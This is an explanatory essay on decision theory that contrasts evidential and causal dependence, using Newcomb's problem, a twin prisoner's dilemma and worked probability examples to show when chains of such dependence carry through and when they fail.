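# Chaining causal and evidential dependence: why the two do not combine into one relation of payoff dependence

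## Two kinds of dependence and the question of chaining them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome, and game theory studies choices whose outcomes depend on what several agents do. Both fields need an account of what depends on a choice. Usually this is easy, because the choice both influences an outcome and is evidence for it. A student who studies for an exam makes a pass more likely, and her studying is also good evidence that she will pass. But a choice can also be evidence for something it does not influence. A voter who decides to go to the polls has some evidence that people who think as she does will go too, though she has no influence on any of them. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have argued over whether such evidence should count when someone decides what to do.

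Dependence can also run through intermediate steps. One person's choice may be evidence of what another person does, and the other person's action may cause a payoff. How the two kinds of dependence combine determines whether the payoff depends on the first person's choice, and in which sense.

### Learning a value and setting it

A variable Y depends evidentially on a variable X if learning the value of X changes the probability of Y. That is, P(Y | x), the probability of Y given that X has the value x, differs from P(Y) for at least some x. This relation is symmetric, so if rain is evidence of a wet street, a wet street is also evidence of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines two propositions as independent when P(A & B) = P(A) × P(B), and swapping A and B does not change that equation.

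Y depends causally on X if setting X from outside changes the probability of Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for such an intervention and P(Y | do(x)) for the resulting probability of Y. In the encyclopedia's example, the gas level and the igniter of a grill determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. A low flame is normally evidence about the position of the gas knob. But if someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, she sets the flame herself. The meat still cooks, but the knob stays where it was, and the flame is no longer evidence of its position. Causal dependence therefore has a direction, running from the flame to the meat and not back to the knob.

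We can calculate this difference using a causal graph, which is a diagram without loops whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The probability of any full set of values is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its direct causes. An intervention that sets X to a chosen value deletes the arrows into X. X's factor in this product becomes 1 for that value, and every other factor stays the same.

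Three variables are enough to make the two relations diverge. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a commuter called Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and also tends to give her a migraine:

banana ← potassium deficiency → migraine

Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The overall probability of each is therefore 0.26 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If Cheryl learns that she is eating a banana, the probability that she has the deficiency rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, which raises the probability of a migraine to about 0.65. If she learns that she is not eating one, the probability of a migraine falls to about 0.12. But if someone makes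 her eat a banana, the arrow from deficiency to banana disappears and the probability of a migraine is 0.26, the same as if someone took the banana away. Her migraine therefore depends on the banana evidentially but not causally.

### Common causes, common effects and screening off

The potassium deficiency is a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so can make them correlated. It also screens off the banana from the migraine, so once Cheryl knows whether she has the deficiency, the banana is no further evidence about the migraine. If she has the deficiency, her chance of a migraine is 0.9 with or without the banana.

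The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He held that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens one off from the other. His example is a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives each a 0.17 probability of being ill. Both would be ill with probability 0.029 if the illnesses were independent, but in the example the probability is 0.073. The correlation vanishes if we consider only nights with tainted food, or only nights without it. Entangled quantum particles are the best-known apparent exception to the principle. It is a sensible guide for people who resemble one another. If two people who cannot communicate keep acting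 alike, something earlier probably shaped both.

An intermediate cause screens off its cause from its effect in the same way. If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and nothing else connects X and Z, then anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Probabilities alone therefore do not distinguish a causal chain from a common cause. In all three of the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, X and Z are correlated until someone learns Y.

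A common effect, X → Y ← Z, behaves the opposite way. It passes no correlation between its causes unless its value is known, and then it usually does. For example, the grill's gas level and igniter may be unrelated, so that learning about one doesn't help predict the other. But if someone sees that there is no flame and then finds that the gas is on, she can conclude that nobody pressed the igniter.

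### Two rules of choice

Each kind of dependence is the basis for a decision rule. Let U be the agent's payoff, a an act, and E an expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), in the form Richard Jeffrey developed, an agent chooses the act with the highest E[U | a]. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest E[U | do(a)].

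Suppose Cheryl gains 1 unit from eating a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. Her evidential values are about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for leaving it, so under EDT she should leave it. Her causal values are −4.2 for eating it and −5.2 for leaving it, so under CDT she should eat it, because she gains the unit without making a migraine more likely.

CDT has several other formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces them from 1972, when Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act. It also covers later versions by Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, which divide the possibilities by what the agent can and cannot influence. The formulations agree wherever their background assumptions hold. An advantage of the do(a) version is that one can read its probabilities off a graph.

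Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two rules conflict. An agent can take either a closed blue box alone or both the blue box and a transparent box containing £1,000. The night before, a very reliable predictor put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. For an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an evidential value of £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both. Causally, the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields £1,000 more whatever the blue box contains.

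People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave rich. Those who favour taking both reply that one-boxers are rich because of what the predictor offered them, much as business-class passengers are rich, but not because of their tickets. They add that a friend who could see inside the blue box would advise taking both, whatever it contained. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than fifty years.

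The smoking lesion is a medical analogue of the problem. It assumes, falsely, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a hidden condition (a lesion in some versions, a gene in others) causes both smoking and cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstinence. The evidential value is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. The causal value of smoking is 1 higher than that of abstaining, however likely cancer is.

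Defenders of EDT have a good reply to this example, called the tickle defence. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, an agent can notice the desire before she acts. The desire already provides all the evidence about the gene, so it screens off the act, and EDT then favours smoking as well. The reply works only where the agent can detect the common cause or its trace. Cheryl cannot, because by stipulation she grabs whatever is at hand and feels no craving.

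Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a different way to reconcile the two sides. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presents their view, everyone should compute expected utility from ordinary conditional probabilities, and the two sides disagree only over whether an act counts as an intervention. If Cheryl believes that her potassium level does not influence her deliberate choice of a banana, she should remove the arrow from potassium level to choice in her graph. P(migraine | banana) then equals P(migraine | do(banana)), and the two rules give the same result. Whether agents are entitled to that belief depends on the case, and it matters a good deal when the correlation is with another person.

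### Two twins in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate, Ada and Bea, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ada's payoffs are as follows, and Bea's are the mirror image.

| | Bea cooperates | Bea defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 2 | 0 |
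| Ada defects | 3 | 1 |

Now let Ada and Bea be psychological twins. They share a disposition that is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting, and each follows it with probability 0.9, independently of whether the other does. Neither can observe the disposition before acting. Their acts match if both follow it or both depart from it, so they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If Ada cooperates, then, the probability that Bea cooperates is 0.82, and if Ada defects it is 0.18. Ada's evidential values are

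- for cooperating, 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 0 = 1.64
- for defecting, 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.36

and under EDT she should cooperate. With p for the probability of a match, cooperating comes out ahead when 2p > p + 3(1 − p), which means p above 0.75.

CDT instead treats Ada's act as an intervention, which cuts it off from the shared disposition, so the probability that Bea cooperates is the same value q whatever Ada does. Cooperating is worth 2q to Ada, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating for every q. Here q is 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

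The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two such problems side by side, one per prisoner. The other prisoner serves as the predictor, because a person in the same predicament is an imperfect replica of oneself. Let r be the sure gain from defecting divided by the gain from the other's cooperation. EDT and CDT recommend different choices when the average reliability of the match exceeds (1 + r)/2. For Ada, r is 1/2, which gives the 0.75 already found. With a thousand dollars set against a million, the threshold is 0.5005, so the replica need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

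Lewis would defect no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because each would be better off defecting whatever the other did. His opponents emphasize instead that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner can expect the partner to cooperate too.

The disagreement persists only if Ada does not know her disposition and regards her act as something the disposition helps to produce. If she knew that the disposition favoured cooperation, she would expect Bea to cooperate with probability 0.9 whether she herself cooperated or defected, so even under EDT she should defect, for an expected payoff of 2.8 rather than 1.8. If she regarded her choice as an intervention, it would give her no evidence about Bea, but it would be odd for her to regard it that way if she knows that she follows the disposition nine times in ten.

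### The chain behind the evidential verdict

Ada's case for cooperating under EDT has two links. Her act is evidence of Bea's act, and Bea's act causes part of Ada's payoff. The numbers separate cleanly. Ada's cooperating rather than defecting raises the probability that Bea cooperates by 0.64, from 0.18 to 0.82. Bea's cooperation is worth 2 to Ada whatever Ada does. The chain therefore contributes 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 in favour of cooperating. Against it stands the 1 unit that Ada causes herself to lose by not defecting, and the remaining 0.28 is the gap between 1.64 and 1.36. A causal decision theorist accepts the link from Bea's act to Ada's payoff and gives the link between the two acts no weight. (Functional decision theory, a later proposal, replaces both relations with dependence through a shared decision procedure.)

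Leslie (1991) described a purer case of the same chain. He imagined a universe with two halves and an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own, since his double will also throw one and hit the bird. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the bird's death. He granted that it is not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done.

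A chain of causal and evidential links does not always make its ends depend on each other. If it did, a game theorist could record whose payoff depends on whose choice by drawing every link of either kind on one diagram and following the lines. But evidence runs in both directions and causation in only one, and two links can be combined in four ways.

| From A to B | From B to C | Example |
|---|---|---|
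| Cause | Cause | The gas level affects the flame, and the flame cooks the meat |
| Evidence | Evidence | A banana is evidence of a potassium deficiency, and the deficiency is evidence of a migraine |
| Evidence | Cause | Ada's act is evidence of Bea's act, and Bea's act affects Ada's payoff |
| Cause | Evidence | Burning kerosene causes a flame, and a flame is evidence that the gas is on |

If B depends on A and C depends on B, either causally or evidentially in each case, does C depend on A causally, evidentially, in both ways or in neither?

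## Why neither kind of dependence chains reliably on its own

A chain of dependence can fail even when all its links are of the same kind. A chain of evidence can end in a statement that its starting point rules out, and a chain of causes can end in an outcome that its starting point does not change.

### Evidence of evidence

A statement A supports a statement B if learning that A is true makes B more probable, that is, if P(B | A) > P(B). Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight, and let

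- A be "the die shows 1"
- B be "the die shows 1 or 2"
- C be "the die shows 2"

A supports B because it raises the probability of B from 1/3 to 1. B supports C because it raises the probability of C from 1/6 to 1/2, but A rules out C.

C still depends evidentially on A here, but in the opposite direction to the one the links suggest. The dependence can also disappear. Let A be "1 or 2", B be "2" and C be "2, 3 or 4". Learning A raises the probability of B from 1/6 to 1/2, and learning B raises the probability of C from 1/2 to 1, but learning A leaves the probability of C at 1/2. The same is true of two independent causes of a common effect, since each is evidence about the effect but not about the other cause.

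In the original example, B supports C because it leaves only two faces, one of which is the 2. A supports B by picking out the other face, so A counts against C. Screening off excludes such cases because it requires that A carry no information about C beyond what B contains.

### The product rule

Suppose that B and its negation, not-B, both screen off A from C. The probability of C given A is then a weighted average of two cases:

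P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not-B | A) × P(C | not-B)

The same equation holds with not-A in place of A. Subtracting one from the other gives

P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)]

The difference that A makes to C is the product of the differences along the two links. For Cheryl, eating a banana raises the probability of a potassium deficiency by about 0.67, and a deficiency raises the probability of a migraine by 0.8. The product is about 0.53, which matches the gap between the 0.65 and 0.12 found earlier. For the twins, Ada's cooperating raises the probability of a cooperative disposition from 0.1 to 0.9, and a cooperative disposition raises the probability that Bea cooperates by the same amount. Each link makes a difference of 0.8, so Ada's cooperating raises the probability that Bea cooperates by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

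Under these conditions, evidential dependence always carries through the chain, because the product of nonzero numbers is never zero. But it weakens with each step, so ten links of 0.8 leave a difference of only about 0.11.

The signs also multiply, so two negative links make a positive one. A flat battery makes it less likely that Tom's alarm rang, and an alarm that rang makes it less likely that he overslept, but a flat battery makes it more likely that he overslept. *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that, under screening off, support carries from one end of a chain to the other but disconfirmation does not.

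Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity*, proved a sufficient condition for causal chains to be transitive when a cause is something that raises the probability of its effect, and discussed how this bears on Newcomb's problem. Tomoji Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, showed that screening off is sufficient for evidential support to be transitive. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, conjecture that Reichenbach may already have known this.

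Shogenji thought that the condition usually holds for testimony. If a witness reports that B, and someone then establishes whether B is true, the report gives no further evidence about whatever B is evidence for. But he noticed an exception. Suppose that living in India is evidence of speaking Hindi, and the Dalai Lama tells you in Hindi that he lives in India. His statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi even if you already knew where he lived.

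### Weaker conditions

Screening off fails in the Dalai Lama case, but support still carries through. Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, explains why. He replaces the equalities in the definition of screening off with inequalities:

- P(C | A and B) ≥ P(C | B)
- P(C | A and not-B) ≥ P(C | not-B)

A may now carry more information about C than B does, provided that the extra information never counts against C. If either inequality is strict, the weighted average above can only be higher than it would be under screening off, and screening off already guarantees support.

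In one of Roche's examples, your reliable daughter Sally reports that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Her report supports the claim that it is a Ferrari, which in turn supports the claim that it is a sports car. Screening off fails because, even if the car is not a Ferrari, Sally's report makes it more likely to be some other sports car. Roche's condition still holds, and the report supports the claim that the car is a sports car.

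Roche's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and he gives an example in which support is transitive without it. Patrick Suppes, in *Non-Markovian Causality in the Social Sciences with Some Theorems on Transitivity* (1986), had also proved transitivity without full screening off. He considered full screening off too restrictive for the models that social scientists use.

Mary Hesse's principle from 1970, which Roche also discusses, gives a different guarantee. If P(B | A) exceeds α, P(C | B) exceeds β, and A does not lower the probability of C once B is known, then P(C | A) exceeds αβ. This sets a minimum for the probability of C given A, but A may still lower the probability of C. If someone draws a card at random, learning that it is red makes it more likely to be a heart, and learning that it is a heart makes it more likely not to be a diamond. Hesse's condition holds, but learning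 that the card is red lowers the probability that it is not a diamond from 3/4 to 1/2.

### How strong correlations have to be

A researcher often knows how strongly A correlates with B and B with C, but has no idea whether B screens off A from C. The two correlations still limit the third. Writing r for the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1,

r(AC) ≥ r(AB) × r(BC) − √[(1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²)]

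The blog post *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* derives the limits by rescaling all three quantities to mean 0 and variance 1, then splitting A and C each into a part that B predicts and a remainder. The predicted parts contribute r(AB) × r(BC) to the correlation between A and C. The remainders have variances 1 − r(AB)² and 1 − r(BC)², and their covariance can be anywhere between plus and minus the square root of the product of those variances.

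| Correlation of each link | A with C if the remainders are uncorrelated | Lowest possible correlation of A with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Another post, *When is correlation transitive*, derives the bound geometrically by treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Two such angles can add up to 106 degrees, more than a right angle, so the correlation between the first and third variables can be negative. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees, and two such angles add up to less than 90, so the third correlation must be positive. In general, two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1.

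Requiring correlations above 0.7 is demanding, because correlations that high are strong by the standards of social science. If Ada's choices correlate at 0.6 with Bea's, and Bea's at 0.6 with a third person's, Ada's choices may be uncorrelated with the third person's, or even negatively correlated with them.

Knowing more about the variables can narrow the range. Each twin follows the shared disposition with probability 0.9. Whether or not their departures from it are independent, both twins follow it with probability at least 0.8, so their acts match at least that often and have a correlation of at least 0.6. The general bound guarantees a correlation of only 0.28.

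### Being upstream and making a difference

In a causal graph, X is an ancestor of Z if a path of arrows leads from X to Z. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defines this relation as the transitive closure of the relation between a variable and its direct causes, so ancestors of ancestors are ancestors by definition. Causal dependence also requires that setting X changes the probability of Z. Z can depend causally only on its ancestors, but it need not depend on all of them.

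A heater has a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2, and it runs only when the dial is at 2. The dial is at 0, and Ada can press a button that moves it to 1.

| | Dial | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Ada does not press | 0 | off |
| Ada presses | 1 | off |
| Someone sets the dial to 2 | 2 | on |

Pressing a button changes a dial's position, and the dial's position determines whether a heater runs. Both links are causal dependence, but pressing the button makes no difference to the heater because it moves the dial between two positions that have the same effect.

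The product rule requires the intermediate step to be a statement, true or false. When that step can take three or more values, as the dial can, screening off no longer guarantees that evidence about the intermediate step is also evidence about the outcome. Suppose that whatever Ada does, there is a 10% chance that someone else turns the dial to 2. Her pressing the button is evidence about the dial's position, the position is evidence about the heater, and the position screens off her act from the heater. Yet the heater has a 10% chance of running whether or not she presses the button.

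Describing the dial more coarsely restores the rule. If we record only whether the dial is at 2, the heater still depends on that, but Ada's act does not affect it, so we can see that the chain breaks between the act and the dial.

### The boulder and the dog bite

Philosophers have debated similar cases while trying to say when one particular event causes another. Hitchcock (2001) discusses two of them in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. In one, from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and given that it was coming, he would not have survived without ducking. But it would be odd to say that the boulder's fall caused him to survive.

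In the other case, from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand just before he is due to set off a bomb. He presses the button with his left hand and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion.

David Lewis accepted these conclusions. On his account, an event e depends on an event c if e would not have occurred without c, and c causes e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. This makes causation transitive by definition.

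Lewis used chains of dependence to handle cases where an effect would have happened even without its cause. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot surely caused the death, but the victim would have died without it. Lewis could connect the shot to the death through an intermediate event, the bullet in flight. Without the shot there would have been no bullet in flight, and if the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the victim would have lived, because it would have been too late for the supervisor to step in.

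Hitchcock handles the assassin case without relying on transitivity. He writes each case as a set of structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. Let T, S and V be 1 if the trainee shoots, the supervisor shoots and the victim dies, and 0 otherwise. Then S = 1 − T, and V is 1 if either T or S is 1. The trainee's shot affects the victim by two routes, directly and through the supervisor, and their effects cancel out. To isolate the direct route, Hitchcock holds S at its actual value, 0. The victim then dies if and only if the trainee shoots. Hitchcock calls such a route active, and counts one event as a cause of another if an active route connects them.

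Neither of the other cases has an active route. The dog bite has only one route, through a variable with three values: no press, a press with the right hand and a press with the left. The bite changes which hand presses the button, but the explosion depends only on whether a hand presses it. Hitchcock calls this a "failure of composition", and it has the same structure as the dial. The boulder has two routes to the hiker's survival, because it endangers him and makes him duck. These routes cancel, and nothing lies between the boulder and the danger that one could hold fixed to separate them.

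L. A. Paul proposed a way to keep causation transitive. The bite affects one aspect of the button press, that it was done with the left hand, while the explosion results from another, that someone pressed the button, so the two links do not form a chain. Hitchcock replied that one can describe the case this way, but that keeping causation transitive is a poor reason to do so if nothing else requires transitivity.

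Hitchcock's own account is more vulnerable in the boulder case. If we add a variable for the boulder's being one metre from the hiker's head and hold it fixed, the route through ducking becomes active, and the boulder counts as saving the hiker after all. Hitchcock excludes this variable because it requires us to imagine a boulder arriving there without having fallen. He acknowledges that his verdict therefore depends partly on which possibilities we are willing to take seriously.

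Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, argues that if we treat causation as transitive, it is very hard to stop everything from causing everything else, because chains that we want to keep apart often pass through the same events. Halpern and Pearl (2005) report in *Causes and Explanations* that Hall instead divides causation into two kinds, production and dependence, and holds that only production is transitive.

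Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone deciding what to do. Lewis and Hitchcock agree that the trainee's shot caused the death, but the victim dies whether or not the trainee shoots. CDT compares the results of setting the act one way or the other, and here they are the same. Redefining "cause" so that causation always chains would not give the trainee more influence over whether the victim lives.

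### When causal chains do carry through

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out to explain why causation usually seems transitive even though it is not. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, considers only "but-for" causes, where a different value of the cause would have changed the effect. If X is a but-for cause of Y and Y of Z, then X is a but-for cause of Z provided that

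- for every value Y can take, some value of X would produce it
- every causal path from X to Z goes through Y

The dial example fails the requirement about values, because nothing Ada does with the button sets the dial to 2. The dog bite example fails it too, because nothing the dog can do in the model would stop the terrorist from pressing the button. The boulder example meets that requirement but fails the one about paths.

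Halpern illustrates a second path with Hall's case of a patient called Billy. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Two doses would kill him. Monday's treatment prevents Tuesday's, and the lack of treatment on Tuesday keeps Billy alive, but Monday's treatment does not, because his disease is not fatal and he would also have survived without treatment on Monday. Body temperature regulation works similarly. Hot weather raises a person's temperature, which sets off the processes that bring it back to normal, but the hot weather is not why it is normal an hour later.

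Halpern also gives a condition, based on default values, under which causation chains. In a billiards shot, if the player does nothing, ball A stays still, and if the player does nothing and ball A stays still, ball B stays still. The shot is therefore a but-for cause of ball B's moving. Chains like this, in which each step happens only if the previous one does, are common, and Halpern thinks this is why causation seems transitive. He admits that his evidence is mostly introspection and an informal poll of colleagues.

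Halpern's most general condition requires an alternative value of X that would lead to some value of Y and, together with that value of Y, to a different value of Z. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, but checking it means working out what happens to Z when X changes, which is what we were supposed to learn from the chain.

### Composing causal effects with probabilities

Halpern's conditions assume that the background facts are fixed. When those facts vary across a population, average effects may not chain, even if the intermediate variable has only two values and lies on every path from cause to effect.

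Suppose a clinic sends letters reminding patients to take a tablet. Half the patients take it if and only if they get a letter, but they would recover whether or not they took it. The other half never take it, though they would recover only if they did. Sending letters raises the share who take the tablet by 50 percentage points. The recovery rate would be 50 points higher if everyone took the tablet than if nobody did. Yet the letters have no effect on recovery, because they influence only the patients for whom the tablet makes no difference.

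Pearl's front-door formula describes a situation in which causal effects do compose. In the smoking lesion, smoking was harmless and a gene caused both smoking and cancer. Suppose instead that the gene exists but smoking also causes cancer, by depositing tar in the lungs:

smoking → tar → cancer, with smoking ← gene → cancer

Nobody can observe the gene, so a comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes its influence with that of smoking. If x is a level of smoking, m a level of tar and y the occurrence of cancer, then

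P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | do(x)) × P(y | do(m))

where the sum runs over the levels of tar. To use the formula without running an experiment, a researcher has to assume that

- smoking affects cancer only through tar
- nothing hidden influences both smoking and tar
- the gene influences tar only through smoking, and no other hidden factor influences both tar and cancer

The researcher also needs data on smokers and non-smokers both with and without tar. The effect of smoking on tar is then simply the observed relation, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The effect of tar on cancer comes from comparing people with the same smoking habits, and weighting the results by how common those habits are:

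P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(x′) × P(y | m, x′)

Suppose that half the population smokes, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, and that cancer has the following probabilities.

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Non-smokers | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Smokers get cancer with probability 0.49 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4) and non-smokers with probability 0.11, a difference of 0.38. Giving everyone tar would make the probability of cancer 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2, and removing it from everyone would make it 0.25, so tar raises the probability of cancer by 0.1. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8, and therefore raises the probability of cancer by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The other 0.30 comes from the gene. EDT would count the whole 0.38 against smoking if the smoker had no other evidence about her genes, and CDT would count only the 0.08.

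The letters example violates the assumption about hidden factors, because the type of patient influences both who takes the tablet and who recovers. But the dial example satisfies the formula, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Causal effects can therefore compose exactly even when the outcome doesn't depend on the act.

### How people judge causal chains

People do draw conclusions from causal chains. *Causal reasoning with forces* describes how people conclude that sanding causes sneezing when they learn that sanding causes dust and dust causes sneezing. They also combine different relations. If they learn that sanding causes dust and dust prevents adhesion, they can infer that sanding prevents adhesion.

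But they do not always do so. *Causal Networks or Causal Islands?* (Johnson and Ahn, 2015) compared two accounts of how people store causal knowledge. People might have one connected network, in which case they should follow a chain from end to end. Or they might have separate "islands", each covering one familiar mechanism, and fail to connect events on different islands. The experimenters asked people about chains in which A causes B and B causes C, to see whether they concluded that A causes C.

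The results supported the islands view. People inferred that the first event caused the last when the whole chain belonged to one familiar mechanism, such as exercising, getting thirsty and drinking water. They were reluctant to do so when the chain joined two mechanisms, as with having sex, becoming pregnant and feeling nauseous, even though they thought both links were strong. In two further experiments, Johnson and Ahn found that the normative accounts of when causation is intransitive could not explain these judgments.

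This complicates Halpern's explanation, since people sometimes decline to call the first event in a chain a cause of the last for reasons unrelated to whether the first affects the last. It also weakens Hitchcock's appeal to common sense about the boulder and the dog bite, because people's reluctance to call something a cause may reflect how they group events in memory. The dial example does not depend on such intuitions, since anyone can check what the heater does when Ada presses the button and when she does not.

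## When a chain mixes evidence and cause

Ada's case for cooperating starts with an evidential link and ends with a causal one. The order can also be reversed, as when an act causes something that is evidence of something else. The two ends of a chain are usually evidentially dependent if the evidential link comes first, but they can have no dependence of either kind if the causal link does.

### Evidence, then cause

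Let A be Ada's act, B Bea's act, and U the part of Ada's payoff that Bea provides, which is 2 if Bea cooperates and 0 if she defects. The expected value of U given Ada's act is always an average over what Bea might do:

E[U | a] = Σ_b P(b | a) × E[U | a, b]

If B screens off A from U, we can drop a from the last term, because Ada's act carries no information about U beyond what Bea's act contains. If in addition nothing influences both B and U, then seeing Bea's act and setting it lead to the same expectation, so E[U | b] = E[U | do(b)]. Under these two conditions,

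E[U | a] = Σ_b P(b | a) × E[U | do(b)]

The twins satisfy both conditions because their shared disposition affects U only through Bea's act. Ada's cooperating therefore raises the expected value of U by the 1.28 found earlier.

The resulting dependence is evidential. The formula looks like the front-door formula, but it contains P(b | a) where the front-door formula has a probability under intervention. Ada has no causal influence on U, even though Bea does. If someone sets Ada's act, Bea still cooperates with probability 0.5, and U is worth 1 whatever Ada does.

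The same two links can also occur when Ada's act does influence U. Suppose Bea waits to see what Ada does and then copies her with probability 0.82. Ada's act is as strong evidence of Bea's as before, and Bea's act still causes U. But the graph is now A → B → U, so Ada's cooperating raises U by 1.28 causally as well, and CDT agrees with EDT that she should cooperate. We can't tell whether Ada's act influences U if we know only that A is evidence of B and that B causes U.

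The chain can fail the condition about common causes even when screening off holds. Suppose that in the earlier example, where smoking deposits tar and a gene influences both smoking and cancer, smoking also stains people's fingers. Smoking screens off the stains from cancer. A doctor who sees stained fingers should use the observed cancer rates, 0.49 for smokers and 0.11 for non-smokers. If she used the rates that would result from making people smoke or abstain, 0.34 and 0.26, she would greatly underestimate how strongly the stains predict cancer.

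### How a shared disposition can reverse the result

When the conditions fail, the chain can point the wrong way. Suppose that U is now 1 if Ada's savings survive the year and 0 if they don't. Bea's cooperation helps. But the disposition that leads the twins to cooperate goes with a trusting nature, which makes Ada easy to defraud. Let B be 1 if Bea cooperates, let C be 1 if the twins' disposition favours cooperating, and let

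P(U = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2B − 0.4C

Making Bea cooperate would raise the probability that Ada's savings survive from 0.3 to 0.5, and Ada's cooperating is still strong evidence that Bea cooperates. Although both links are positive, Ada's cooperating is evidence that she will lose her savings.

| | Bea cooperates | The disposition is cooperative | The savings survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.304 |
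| Ada defects | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.496 |

Ada's act is evidence about U by two routes. The route through Bea contributes 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 in favour of the savings. The route from the disposition straight to the savings contributes 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. The sum is 0.304 − 0.496 = −0.192, so someone who followed only the chain through Bea would get the direction wrong.

If the disposition has a milder effect, with 0.16 replacing 0.4 in the equation, the routes cancel, and the savings survive with probability 0.52 whether Ada cooperates or defects. Her act is still evidence of Bea's, and Bea's act still affects the savings, but Ada's act is no evidence about the savings. Such a cancellation requires exact numbers, so one would rarely expect it by chance. The reversal occurs with any coefficient above 0.16.

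### Cause, then evidence

Suppose a barometer reads low exactly when a storm is coming or someone has tampered with it. The probability of a storm is 0.3, the probability of tampering is 0.5, and the two are independent.

tampering → low reading ← storm

The barometer reads low with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A low reading therefore raises the probability of a storm from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. Tampering makes a low reading certain, when its probability would otherwise be 0.3. So tampering causes a low reading, and a low reading indicates a storm. But tampering does not cause storms, and it doesn't indicate them either, because the probability of a storm given tampering is still 0.3.

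A low reading is evidence of a storm only because storms produce low readings. If we know that tampering was enough to produce this one, it no longer gives us a reason to suspect a storm.

Tampering does become informative about the storm once someone has seen the barometer. Given a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.3 if there was tampering and 1 if there was not, since nothing else could explain the reading. For someone who has seen the low reading, learning of tampering is therefore evidence against a storm and lowers its probability from 0.46 back to 0.3.

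As with Ada and Bea, the result depends on the graph, not just on the two links. In each case below, one thing causes a second, which is evidence of a third.

- A fall in air pressure causes a low reading, and a low reading is evidence of a storm. The fall in pressure also helps cause the storm, so the chain's ends are causally dependent.
- Eating a banana causes Cheryl to have a banana skin in her bag, and the skin is evidence that she will have a migraine. The banana is evidence of the migraine too, through her potassium deficiency, but does not cause it.
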